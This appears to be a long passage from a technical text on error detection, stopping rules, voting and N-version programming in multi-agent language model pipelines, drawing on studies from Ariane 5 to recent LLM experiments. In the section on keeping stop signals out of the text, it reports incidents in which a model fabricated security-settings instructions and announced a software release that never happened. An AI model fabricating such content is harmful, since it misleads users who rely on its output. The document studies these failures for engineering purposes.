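A detector can examine how the agents produced an answer instead of the answer itself. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, recorded traces from a stock market assistant with three agents and a research and writing assistant with nine. They extracted 16 features from each trace, including the number of steps, the tools used, the time taken and the tokens consumed.

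Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if it departed from the path an annotator had set for that request (drift), if any agent or tool ran more than once (a cycle), or if the software recorded an error. The research set has 894 traces, 321 normal and 573 anomalous. They give the size of the stock market set as 4,275, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725. That is also the product of the 525 user prompts, three kinds of system prompt and three models they used, so 4,275 is probably a misprint.

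The best method was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and learns from labelled examples. The table shows its results on the 15% of traces held back for testing. The counts of normal traces flagged are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| System | Accuracy | Anomalies missed | Normal traces flagged | Accuracy if it flagged everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | 98.0% | 13 of 438 | 1 of 271 | 61.8% |
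| Research and writing | 94.8% | 1 of 86 | 6 of 49 | 63.7% |

Another method, SVDD, learns a boundary around normal traces and flags whatever falls outside it. It reached 96.5% and 89.6%. It trains only on normal traces, which are easier to collect than labelled failures.

These accuracies are high partly because of how the labels are defined. A trace with more steps than distinct steps contains a repeated step, which makes it an anomaly by definition. Both step counts were among the detectors' most important features. Recorded errors also aren't silent in the sense used here, because the software has already detected them. Each stock market prompt appears in nine traces, so if Pathak and colleagues split the data by trace rather than by prompt, nearly every test prompt was also in the training data.

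The missed anomalies tended to be short runs that left the expected path without a cycle or a recorded error, and their features looked normal. The reader agent that copies the wrong column is even harder to catch, since it calls the right tools in the right order and finishes on time. Its trace is normal under these labels, so even a perfect detector would not flag it. Trace detectors are useful for finding loops, wasted work and agents that go off course, but they do not test whether the answer is right.

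Class balance also matters. More than 60% of the traces were anomalous, compared with 59 wrong reports in 1,000 in the running example. A detector that flags 6 of every 49 normal runs would stop about 115 of the 941 right reports, though that rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 49 normal traces.

### Keeping the stop signal out of the text

A pipeline that detects an error can still fail if the warning reaches the next agent as ordinary text, as the error message did in Wu's Hugging Face incident. That incident was one of four involving fabrication in Wu's corpus, which covers 22 silent incidents over about eight weeks. In another, a monitoring alert entered the chat history as though the assistant had written it. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question about software architecture, and the model replied with made-up instructions for changing the computer's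 security settings.

The opposite confusion silenced the system for 13 hours. An agent saved notes about a finished task in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, apparently an ordinary name. The surrounding software reserved that file for control, and if it had any content, the software instructed the model to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. The message gateway removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user received nothing.

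Wu's most important fix for the Hugging Face incident was a single redirection operator that sent diagnostic messages to the operating system's separate error channel. The system now also tags alerts and removes them before assembling the model's context, prevents the model's file tools from writing to reserved files, and labels each source by credibility. Prompt warnings against making things up come last. After they were added, the kinds of unsupported claim they targeted fell by 53% to 92% in one job, but Wu does not consider prompts sufficient on their own.

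Separating errors from data would not have stopped every fabrication. One evening digest announced a software release that had never happened, after the model received an accurate but unlabelled list of research papers. People reading the output discovered around 70% of the failures, even though the system ran thousands of automated tests. The study covers only one system, and its operator and an AI assistant classified the incidents, so the frequencies may not apply elsewhere.

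The first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket, flight V88 on 4 June 1996, failed in a similar way. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, one active and one backup, to measure its orientation and movement. Both ran software from the slower Ariane 4, including an alignment routine that had no purpose after lift-off. About 37 seconds into the flight, this routine tried to store a number that was too large for a 16-bit field. The software raised an exception, and the processor stopped, as its specification required.

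The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which interpreted it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered off course, broke up and destroyed itself. The backup could not take over because it had halted on the same number. The European Space Agency's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), lists the simultaneous failure of both units among the causes. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board criticised the design for guarding mainly against random hardware faults. A second copy of the same software does not protect against a common-mode failure, in which several components fail on the same input for the same reason.

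In Schneider's terms, the reference unit halted on failure but lacked a usable failure status. A language model pipeline has the same weakness if the reader writes "I could not find the revenue" in the field where the analyst expects a figure. The stop signal has to be separate from the text that the next agent reads, such as in a status field of the record that only the orchestrating software reads. The software calls the analyst only if the status is "complete" and every assertion passes. Otherwise, it sends the explanation to a log or a person. A missing or unreadable status should also count as a stop. The reader may set the status when it abstains, but the software must be able to override a "complete", much as Schneider's storage processes halt a processor that has not detected its own fault.

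Stopping is not always safe. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends that no sensor stop sending its best available data. A rocket in flight cannot wait for someone to investigate, whereas a business report usually can. If a pipeline controls something that must keep running, an output labelled as an estimate may be better than none.

### How false alarms add up

Every additional check can also stop a correct run. If each of the three stages has a check that raises a false alarm on 2% of correct inputs, independently of the others, the share of correct runs that halt somewhere is

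1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059,

or about 5.9%. This is the same calculation as for the wrong reports, but it applies to the 941 runs that would have been right, so about 55 of them stop. If each check also catches 80% of the errors made at its own stage, the pipeline stops about 48 wrong reports and delivers 11. More than half of the stops are then false alarms, before anyone decides whether to retry or go back to an earlier result.

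Ten stages with the same checks would halt about 18% of correct runs. Keeping that share to 2% over three stages would require each check to raise a false alarm on only about 0.7% of correct inputs. Fewer correct runs would halt if the false alarms fell on the same runs, for instance if one badly scanned document triggered all three checks.

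## Repeating the work and taking a vote

Assertions and confidence thresholds are used to check for problems within a single run. Running a job twice and comparing the results, as Schneider's paired processors do, can detect an error but not correct it. With a third copy, the two that agree can outvote the one that errs, so the job can continue, as Florida State University's course notes explain.

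The idea of a majority vote among unreliable parts goes back to von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952). In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (1962), Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated how much it could improve the reliability of the computers of the time.

### What a third copy adds

Let each copy err with probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err or if all three do. There are three possible pairs, and each errs alone with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). All three copies err with probability *p*³. The chance of a wrong majority is therefore

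3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

With an error rate of 2%, the chance that at least two of three independent runs are wrong is 0.0012 − 0.000016, or about 0.12%. If the reader, the analyst and the writer each run three times with a vote after every stage, the share of wrong reports is 1 − (1 − 0.00118)³, or about 0.35%. This reduces the number of wrong reports per 1,000 from 59 to about 3.5, but each report takes nine model calls instead of three.

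The same nine calls help less if the designer runs the whole pipeline three times and votes only on the final report. Each run is then wrong with probability 0.059, and the formula gives about 10 wrong reports in 1,000. A reader's mistake in one run and a faulty total in another are enough to spoil two of the three reports, but a vote after each stage would have removed both errors. Lyons and Vanderkulk found a much larger effect in hardware. A computer with a 37% chance of surviving its mission would have about a 31% chance if engineers tripled it as a whole, and a 95% chance if they divided the tripled computer into 60 modules with a vote after each.

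The figure of 3.5 assumes that the copies err independently and that each is right more than half the time, since a majority vote among less accurate copies is wrong more often than a single copy. It also assumes that their shared input is correct, that there is one right answer, and that the voter recognises that answer whenever it appears. The voter must never fail, which is nearly true of a program that compares numbers but not of a language model acting as judge. A judge that spoiled 1% of votes would leave about 33 wrong reports in 1,000. The formula also makes the pessimistic assumption that any two wrong copies agree with each other. If they give different wrong answers, there is no majority and the pipeline can stop.

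### Deciding whether two answers match

Early voting circuits compared bits, which either match or do not, but language models can write the same answer in different ways. Three readers might return "$300 million", "300,000,000" and "0.3 billion dollars", and a program that compares the exact text would find no majority even though all three are right. Typed outputs solve much of this problem because the software can convert each figure to a plain number before comparing them.

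Longer answers have to be compared by meaning. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by their embeddings, which are numerical representations that place similar texts close together. The system takes its answer from the largest group and adds more agents if the vote is close. This grouping can separate answers that mean the same thing or combine answers that don't. "Revenue for 2025 was 300 million" and "Revenue for 2024 was 300 million" differ by one digit, so a similarity measure could easily group them together, and the vote would miss the error in the year.

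Some jobs also have more than one right answer, which can split the vote. Suppose a filing gives revenue both before and after returns, and seven readers look for "revenue". Two might report the first figure, two the second and three last year's. Last year's figure wins, although four of the seven readers chose a defensible number. Clearer instructions would fix this case, but they won't make three good drafts from the writer agent match word for word, so the designer can only put parts of the drafts to a vote, such as the figures they quote.

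Voting doesn't help when the error is in the document, because every copy of the model reads the same misprint. Identical copies can also make the same mistake on a correct input. *EvoMAS* (2026), a study of a system that evolves multi-agent designs, describes a run in which five of six workers misplaced the parentheses in the same way when translating a logical expression into Python. The aggregator still found the right answer because it reran the calculation instead of following the 5–1 vote.

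Patel and colleagues calculate that five voters reduce an error rate of 5% to 0.11%. They assume that calls with different random seeds err independently and that wrong answers rarely match. The first assumption looks doubtful for copies of one model, because Li and Hai found that a majority vote of three samples from the same model was barely better than a single sample (*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, 2026).

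### A vote that can refuse

A rule that always returns the majority treats a 2–1 result like a 3–0 result, even though the split vote is a warning. A pipeline can instead stop unless agreement is high. The table compares the rules over 1,000 of the reader's jobs. In the last two columns, 10 of the reader's 20 errors come from documents that it misreads every time, and the other 10 are random.

| Rule | Wrong answers, independent errors | Jobs stopped | Wrong answers, half the errors shared | Jobs stopped |
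|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Two copies must agree | 0.4 | 39 | 10.1 | 20 |
| Majority of three | 1.2 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Three copies must agree | 0.008 | 59 | 10.0 | 30 |

If errors are independent, requiring all three copies to agree removes nearly all of them, but it also stops 59 jobs, and in most of those two of the three copies were right. If half of the errors are shared, every voting rule passes on at least 10 wrong answers, and the stricter rules mainly stop more jobs.

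In experiments, comparing repeated runs has worked better for flagging unreliable answers than for choosing correct ones. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three runs of an agent raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, to 87–88%. But the agents then answered only 54–62% of the questions, and about one in eight unanimous answers was still wrong.

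The reliability of unanimous answers depends heavily on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of four models from different families. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of problems and were right on 99.5% of those. Unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on the science questions of GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. The study attributes this limit on accuracy to errors that the models share. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are both multiple-choice, which probably makes models more likely to agree on a wrong answer.

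The agents also have to vote before they talk to each other. In the medical question-answering system of *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), agents discuss a case until they agree. Their final agreement distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, because the discussion ends in agreement either way. How quickly they agreed was more informative: 13.4% of their answers were wrong when they agreed at once, compared with 58.2% when they took until the fourth round. A pipeline that uses agreement to detect errors should therefore record the agents' first, independent answers.

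Where to set the bar depends on costs, as it did for confidence thresholds. Li and Hai studied committees that approve or reject an item if at least *k* of *n* members approve. The best *k* depends on

κ = (probability of a bad item × cost of accepting it) ÷ (probability of a good item × cost of rejecting it).

If 59 reports in 1,000 are wrong and delivering one is 50 times as bad as stopping a right one, κ is about 3.1. The best rule is stricter when κ is higher. Li and Hai tested this on votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truth of answers. Simple majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 on their scale. Choosing *k* by how harmful each kind of error is, while treating the models' errors as independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Also allowing for shared errors cut it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from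 weighing the harms, which doesn't require knowing how errors overlap.

They also found that a unanimous "approve" can be weaker evidence of quality than a less one-sided vote if members share their errors more on bad items than on good ones.

A designer doesn't have to fix the number of votes in advance. *BARS* (2026) samples answers one at a time, using statistical bounds that stay valid whenever sampling stops. It can end without naming a majority answer if it doesn't establish one within its budget. The bounds apply only to which answer the model gives most often, and that answer may still be wrong.

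### MAKER: one step per agent

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined voting with an extreme division of labour. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), so a model that errs once in 1,000 steps would have almost no chance of finishing.

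MAKER assigns each agent a single move. The agent receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. It does not receive the rest of the history, so that text cannot confuse it, but it also cannot detect an earlier agent's mistake.

For every step, the system keeps sampling answers until one has *k* more votes than any other. Two answers match only if both the move and the position are identical. The system discards any response that is too long or in the wrong format and draws another. Meyerson and colleagues treat a malformed answer as a sign that the reasoning behind it has also gone wrong, whereas most software tries to repair it.

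To calculate how reliable this is, let *p* now be the probability that a vote is *right*, and suppose that all wrong votes go to a single rival answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins and swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The result is a sequence in which the rival wins. The original has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as probable as its mirror image. This is true of every such pair, and the probability that the right answer wins is therefore

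1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The table applies the formula to a million steps with a 2% error rate per vote.

| Lead required, *k* | Average votes per step | Expected errors per million steps | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 416 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 8.5 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.17 | 84% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.0035 | 99.6% |

Requiring one more vote of lead divides the errors by 49, the ratio of right votes to wrong ones. The rule also adds few votes. A majority of three that calls the third copy only when the first two differ uses about 2.04 votes per step and leaves 1,184 errors per million. A lead of two uses about 2.08 votes and leaves 416, because after a split it keeps sampling until one answer is two votes ahead.

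The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At the same 2% error rate, a 95% chance of a perfect run takes *k* = 5 for a million steps and *k* = 7 for a billion. If *s* is the number of steps and *c* the cost of one sample, the total cost is roughly

*csk* / (2*p* − 1),

divided by the share of responses that the system keeps. Total cost therefore grows slightly faster than the number of steps.

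Voting costs more when each agent does several steps at once, because whole sequences of steps have to match. With *m* steps per agent, the cost rises by a factor of about 1/*p*^(*m*−1), where *p* is the probability that a step is correct. At a 2% error rate per step, the factor is about 7 for 100 steps per agent and 24,000 for 500.

### The million-step run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on a random sample of steps and projected each model's cost. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors, but the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which does not reason at length before answering, was by far the cheapest proprietary model and saved thousands of dollars. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have cost even less, but its hosting service was less reliable.

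The run required a lead of three votes, which by the formula gives a 95% chance of a perfect run if the error rate per vote is below about 0.37%. About one in 1,000 of GPT-4.1-mini's ordinary responses was wrong. With at least three votes on each step, the run took more than 3.1 million model calls, and all 1,048,575 moves were correct. Accepting the first answer to reach three votes would have worked too. Most steps finished within the first three rounds, so the contested ones added very little to the total number of calls.

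In the preliminary test, two runs over 10,000 steps had no error in common, but the errors in the full run were not fully independent. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there would have been one or two such steps at most, but there were many more when the system allowed long responses and repaired bad formatting. Responses of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. Discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, because they were so rare, but it removed many of the double errors. Rejecting malformed answers also removed many of them.

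Step 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top. Some agents mistook the first disk in the list for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 14, which lay at the bottom of the peg under ten smaller disks. The two leading wrong answers contained this illegal move but recorded the resulting position differently, so the strict matching rule split their votes. The right answer won, and further samples confirmed its lead.

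An assertion could have settled this step with less computation. The program that read the answers checked that all 20 disks were present but not that every disk lay on a larger one or at the bottom, a rule both wrong positions break. Meyerson and colleagues wanted to test voting, but a designer who wants a correct result should run such a check before counting votes.

### Tasks without a known plan

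Meyerson and colleagues respond to two objections to using Towers of Hanoi as a test. The first is that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. They accept this because they wanted to test reliability over many steps, not find a new solution. The second is that many real tasks can tolerate a few errors. They answer that some safety-critical tasks cannot, and that a task with no room for error exposes faults that would otherwise go unnoticed.

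The bigger difficulty for a business pipeline is that the experiment's prompt contained the whole strategy, so the models didn't have to work out the steps. The researchers separate *execution*, which means following a plan, from *insight*, which means producing one, and say that the experiment covers only execution. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an account by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, likewise names planning and idea generation as the next step. In the running example, adding up the four divisions' figures is execution, while deciding which figures a report on the company needs is closer to insight, and more than one choice may be reasonable.

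Meyerson and colleagues propose that agents also vote on how to divide a task. In a preliminary version, some agents propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the parts are small enough to solve. With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the system solved all the test multiplications of two five-digit numbers and 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication still has one right answer and well-known ways to divide it, so this is a modest step towards open-ended work. They leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided finely enough, and how to compare proposals that differ in wording or approach.

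Knowing the plan is not enough either. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the full strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of *n* pieces change places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. For *n* = 13 that is only 195 moves, but a few were "hard steps", on which a model was wrong more than half the time. On such steps, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. If each vote is right with probability 0.4, the right answer wins 23% of the time when an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, and 12% when it needs a lead of five.

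OpenAI's o4-mini, with a required lead of three votes, solved 76% of puzzles at *n* = 11, 16% at 12 and none at 13. GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle at *n* = 14, none at 15 and 96% at 16, so the length of the task did not cause its failure at 15.

Pushkin and Abbé's own method treats disagreement between samples as a sign of a possible error. If all the samples for a step agree, the system accepts the move, so it misses any mistake that every sample makes. Otherwise, it asks the model to predict eight moves ahead, starting from the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote among those predictions. Looking ahead can reveal that a bad move leads to a contradiction. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles at *n* = 13.

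An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much voting will help. One reader agent might have a 2% chance of error on every document, while another always misreads the same 2% of documents, and both would score 98% in a test. With a required lead of five votes, the first would make 0.0035 errors per million jobs and the second 20,000. Running each test document twice would distinguish them, because the first reader would be wrong both times on about 0.4 documents in 1,000 and the second on 20.

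The hard steps in Checkers Jumping differed considerably from model to model, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest combining several models. Software engineers tried a similar remedy decades earlier by having separate teams write the same program.

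## Independent programs that fail on the same inputs

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1978. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs, or versions, all run on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority result.

The method rests on the conjecture that teams working separately will seldom make the same mistakes. Calculations of its benefits usually made the stronger assumption that failures are statistically independent, as the formula for a majority of three does. Some systems used two versions to detect errors instead of masking them. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the results differed.

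The analyst agent in a pipeline could write a program to compute the totals instead of adding them up itself. Three different models could each write one, and the pipeline could vote on the programs' outputs. How much the vote helps depends on how often the programs' bugs affect the same documents.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each write the same program, which uses radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The program checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and combines them into 241 true-or-false outputs.

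Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and the finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program because a shared set might have filtered out the same bugs from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its outputs differed from those of a reference program.

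Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together. Under independence, the expected number is

1,000,000 × (1 − P₀ − P₁),

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails on an input and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. Knight and Leveson don't print the result, but their failure rates imply about 127, which is also the figure in The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data. Joint failures were therefore about ten times as common as independence predicts. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

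Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so a shared education at one university explains little of the overlap. One program from Irvine failed on 97 inputs, and one program from Virginia also failed on 94 of those. If the two programs had failed independently, they would have shared about 0.2 failures on average.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, but forgot that they also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought none of the common faults came from unclear wording in the specification, which an earlier experiment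 had helped to debug.

Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from their result. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, most of the students had little professional experience, and every program solved the same problem. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others. When supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, their paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* described it as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

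Voting still helped on average, even though the programs failed the test of independence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that majority votes among three of the 27 programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some trios did considerably worse than some single programs. Shared faults were rarer in another experiment with 20 programs, *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, where fewer than 12% of the 61 faults showed any positive correlation, and proper testing would easily have caught most of those.

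### Why separate work does not make failures independent

The programs in such experiments can fail together even if the programmers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is expected if some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(*x*) be the share of their programs that fail on input *x*. This is the difficulty of the input. The chance *p* that a randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input is the average difficulty, E[θ]. Now choose two programs separately. On a given input *x*, each fails with probability θ(*x*), and since neither choice affects the other, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

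P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ) = *p*² + Var(θ).

The middle step uses the definition of variance. If the programs failed independently, both would fail with probability *p*², so the excess over *p*² equals the variance of the difficulty. The excess is zero only if all inputs that occur are equally hard.

Suppose 90% of documents are easy, with a 1% chance that a program fails on them, and 10% are hard, with an 11% chance. The average failure rate is the familiar 2%:

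0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.02.

Two programs fail together with probability

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11² = 0.0013,

which is 1.3 documents in 1,000. Independence predicts 0.4, and the variance supplies the other 0.9. Over half of all failures fall on the hard documents, so when one program fails, the document is probably a hard one. The chance that the second program also fails then rises from 2% to 6.5%.

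Voting achieves less as failures concentrate on fewer inputs. Every row of this table has an average failure rate of 2%.

| How difficulty varies | Two versions both fail, per 1,000 | Majority of three fails, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on every input | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1% on most inputs, 11% on a tenth of them | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 0% on most inputs, 50% on 4% of them | 10 | 20 |
| 0% on most inputs, 80% on 2.5% of them | 16 | 22.4 |

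In the third row, the vote is no better than a single version, and in the last row it is worse. Eckhardt and Lee prove that majority voting can't do worse on average than a single version if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. When an input does make more than half fail, adding versions makes the vote more likely to be wrong, as happened on the hard steps in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles.

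Even when voting reduces failures, assuming that programs fail independently can greatly overstate the reduction. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population in which a program fails on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Voting among five versions reduces failures about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than 100,000-fold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

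The formula gives an average over all the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can do better or worse. It is also hard to apply to a new system because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, estimating how difficulty varies would require many separately written versions.

### When different methods can beat independence

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every version comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered what happens if a project forces its teams to work differently, for example by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. An input then has two difficulties, θ_A for programs written by method A and θ_B for those written by method B. The same reasoning gives

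P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example with two kinds of documents, suppose method A has trouble with one tenth of the documents, perhaps the scanned ones, and method B with a different tenth, perhaps those with nested tables. Each method still fails on 11% of its hard documents, 1% of the rest and 2% overall. If one version uses method A and the other uses method B, both fail on 0.3 documents in 1,000, compared with 0.4 if their failures were independent and 1.3 if both used the same method.

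This is only a theoretical possibility until someone finds methods with opposite weaknesses, and using different languages or tools doesn't guarantee that. For votes among three versions, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for choosing the best mix of methods without assuming conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### Measuring the overlap between two versions

A count of joint failures depends on how often each version fails, so comparing pairs requires a standard measure. One such measure of error correlation is φ (phi). If two versions fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and both fail with probability *p*₁₂, then

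φ = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

φ is 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if their failures overlap as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less. If one version never fails, φ is undefined.

When failures are rare, φ can be small even if two versions fail together much more often than chance would predict. In the example above with easy and hard documents, φ for two versions written by the same method is only about 0.05, though they fail together more than three times as often as independent versions would. In the earlier voting example, where two readers each get 20 jobs in 1,000 wrong and share 10 of them, φ is about 0.5.

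φ also falls well short of 1 when a reliable program shares all its failures with a less reliable one. One of Knight and Leveson's programs failed on 71 inputs, and another failed on the same 71 plus 356 more. The formula gives a φ of 0.41 for this pair.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding tools. The tools ran 23 models in total, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the 21 rejected, 17 failed loudly, with 12 not delivering the required program and 5 crashing. The other 4 ran and gave wrong output.

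The 48 accepted versions then ran on a million random inputs. Of these versions, 27 never failed, compared with 6 of the 27 student programs. The Shape of Code cautions against concluding that models write more reliable code than people, because human programmers in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, while independence predicts 115. The ratio of 3.7 is lower than Knight and Leveson's ten because one bad version failed on 10,469 inputs, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that version, independence would predict about 31 joint failures, and the observed number would still be at least 419. Among the 13 Pascal versions, there were 419 joint failures, compared with an expected 2.7.

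Changing the language or the tool did not remove the overlap. φ can be calculated only when both versions in a pair failed at least once. It was exactly 1 in 81 of the 146 such pairs written in different languages and in 87 of the 158 such pairs from different coding tools.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The circumcircle can be much larger when the points are nearly in a line. For points at (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1 and the circumcircle a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, the faulty versions wrongly report that the points don't fit.

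Ron and colleagues attribute most of the failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The circle condition seems hard rather than ambiguous, since it is clear what it means for points to fit inside a circle. They did find an ambiguity in how to compare angles, where two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic gave different answers after rounding. Clearer wording could fix the angle comparison but might not stop models from using the wrong circle.

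### What the vote removed

Ron and colleagues next calculated how a majority vote would have done for every possible group of three versions, 17,296 groups in all.

| Failures per million inputs | Single versions | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst case | 10,469 | 419 |

The mean fell by two thirds, but the median was already zero before voting. The worst version accounts for 56% of all single-version failures. Without it, the mean for a single version would be about 173 instead of 387.

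The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 versions, including the worst one, fail on the same 419 inputs. Whenever a group contains two of these 18, the vote fails on all 419. These shared failures make up about 157 of the 387 failures in the average version, and voting reduces that part only to 131. The other 230 or so are failures that few versions share, and voting removes nearly all of them. Without the worst version, voting lowers the mean from about 173 to 123, a reduction of less than a third.

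Voting in this experiment therefore mostly protected against picking one very bad program. A longer acceptance test might have provided the same protection, if someone had the right answers to test against. A program that fails on 10,469 inputs in a million has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

### A wider test on 224 problems

Measuring how common such shared mistakes are takes more than one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-v3.2 and the open model GPT-OSS. Each model wrote five solutions for every combination of five languages and three prompting styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of solutions that failed a few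 basic tests.

The researchers scored a single solution or a majority vote as correct only if it passed every test for the problem. Average reliability was 0.88 for a single solution, 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. These averages give each problem its own weight and should not be read as typical success rates, especially as only about 68% of the pooled retained solutions passed every test. They had also removed problems that were very easy or very hard for an earlier set of models.

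Nogueira and colleagues divided the reliability gain from voting by the gain that voting would have achieved if failures were independent. The ratio was 0.43 for three versions and 0.44 for five. If the five versions had failed independently, reliability would thus have reached about 0.95 instead of 0.91.

| What the versions in a vote of three have in common | Share of the possible gain | Share when they differ |
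|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models mattered most. With five solutions from the same model, the share fell to 0.24. Changing the prompt hardly helped, even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. The best pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for GPT-OSS alone.

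Independence here assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, although the researchers analysed the overlap on edge cases separately. Some of the missing gain therefore reflects differences in difficulty of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described, rather than habits peculiar to language models. A voter loses the gain either way, but different training might correct a shared habit, while an input that is hard for everyone will probably remain hard.

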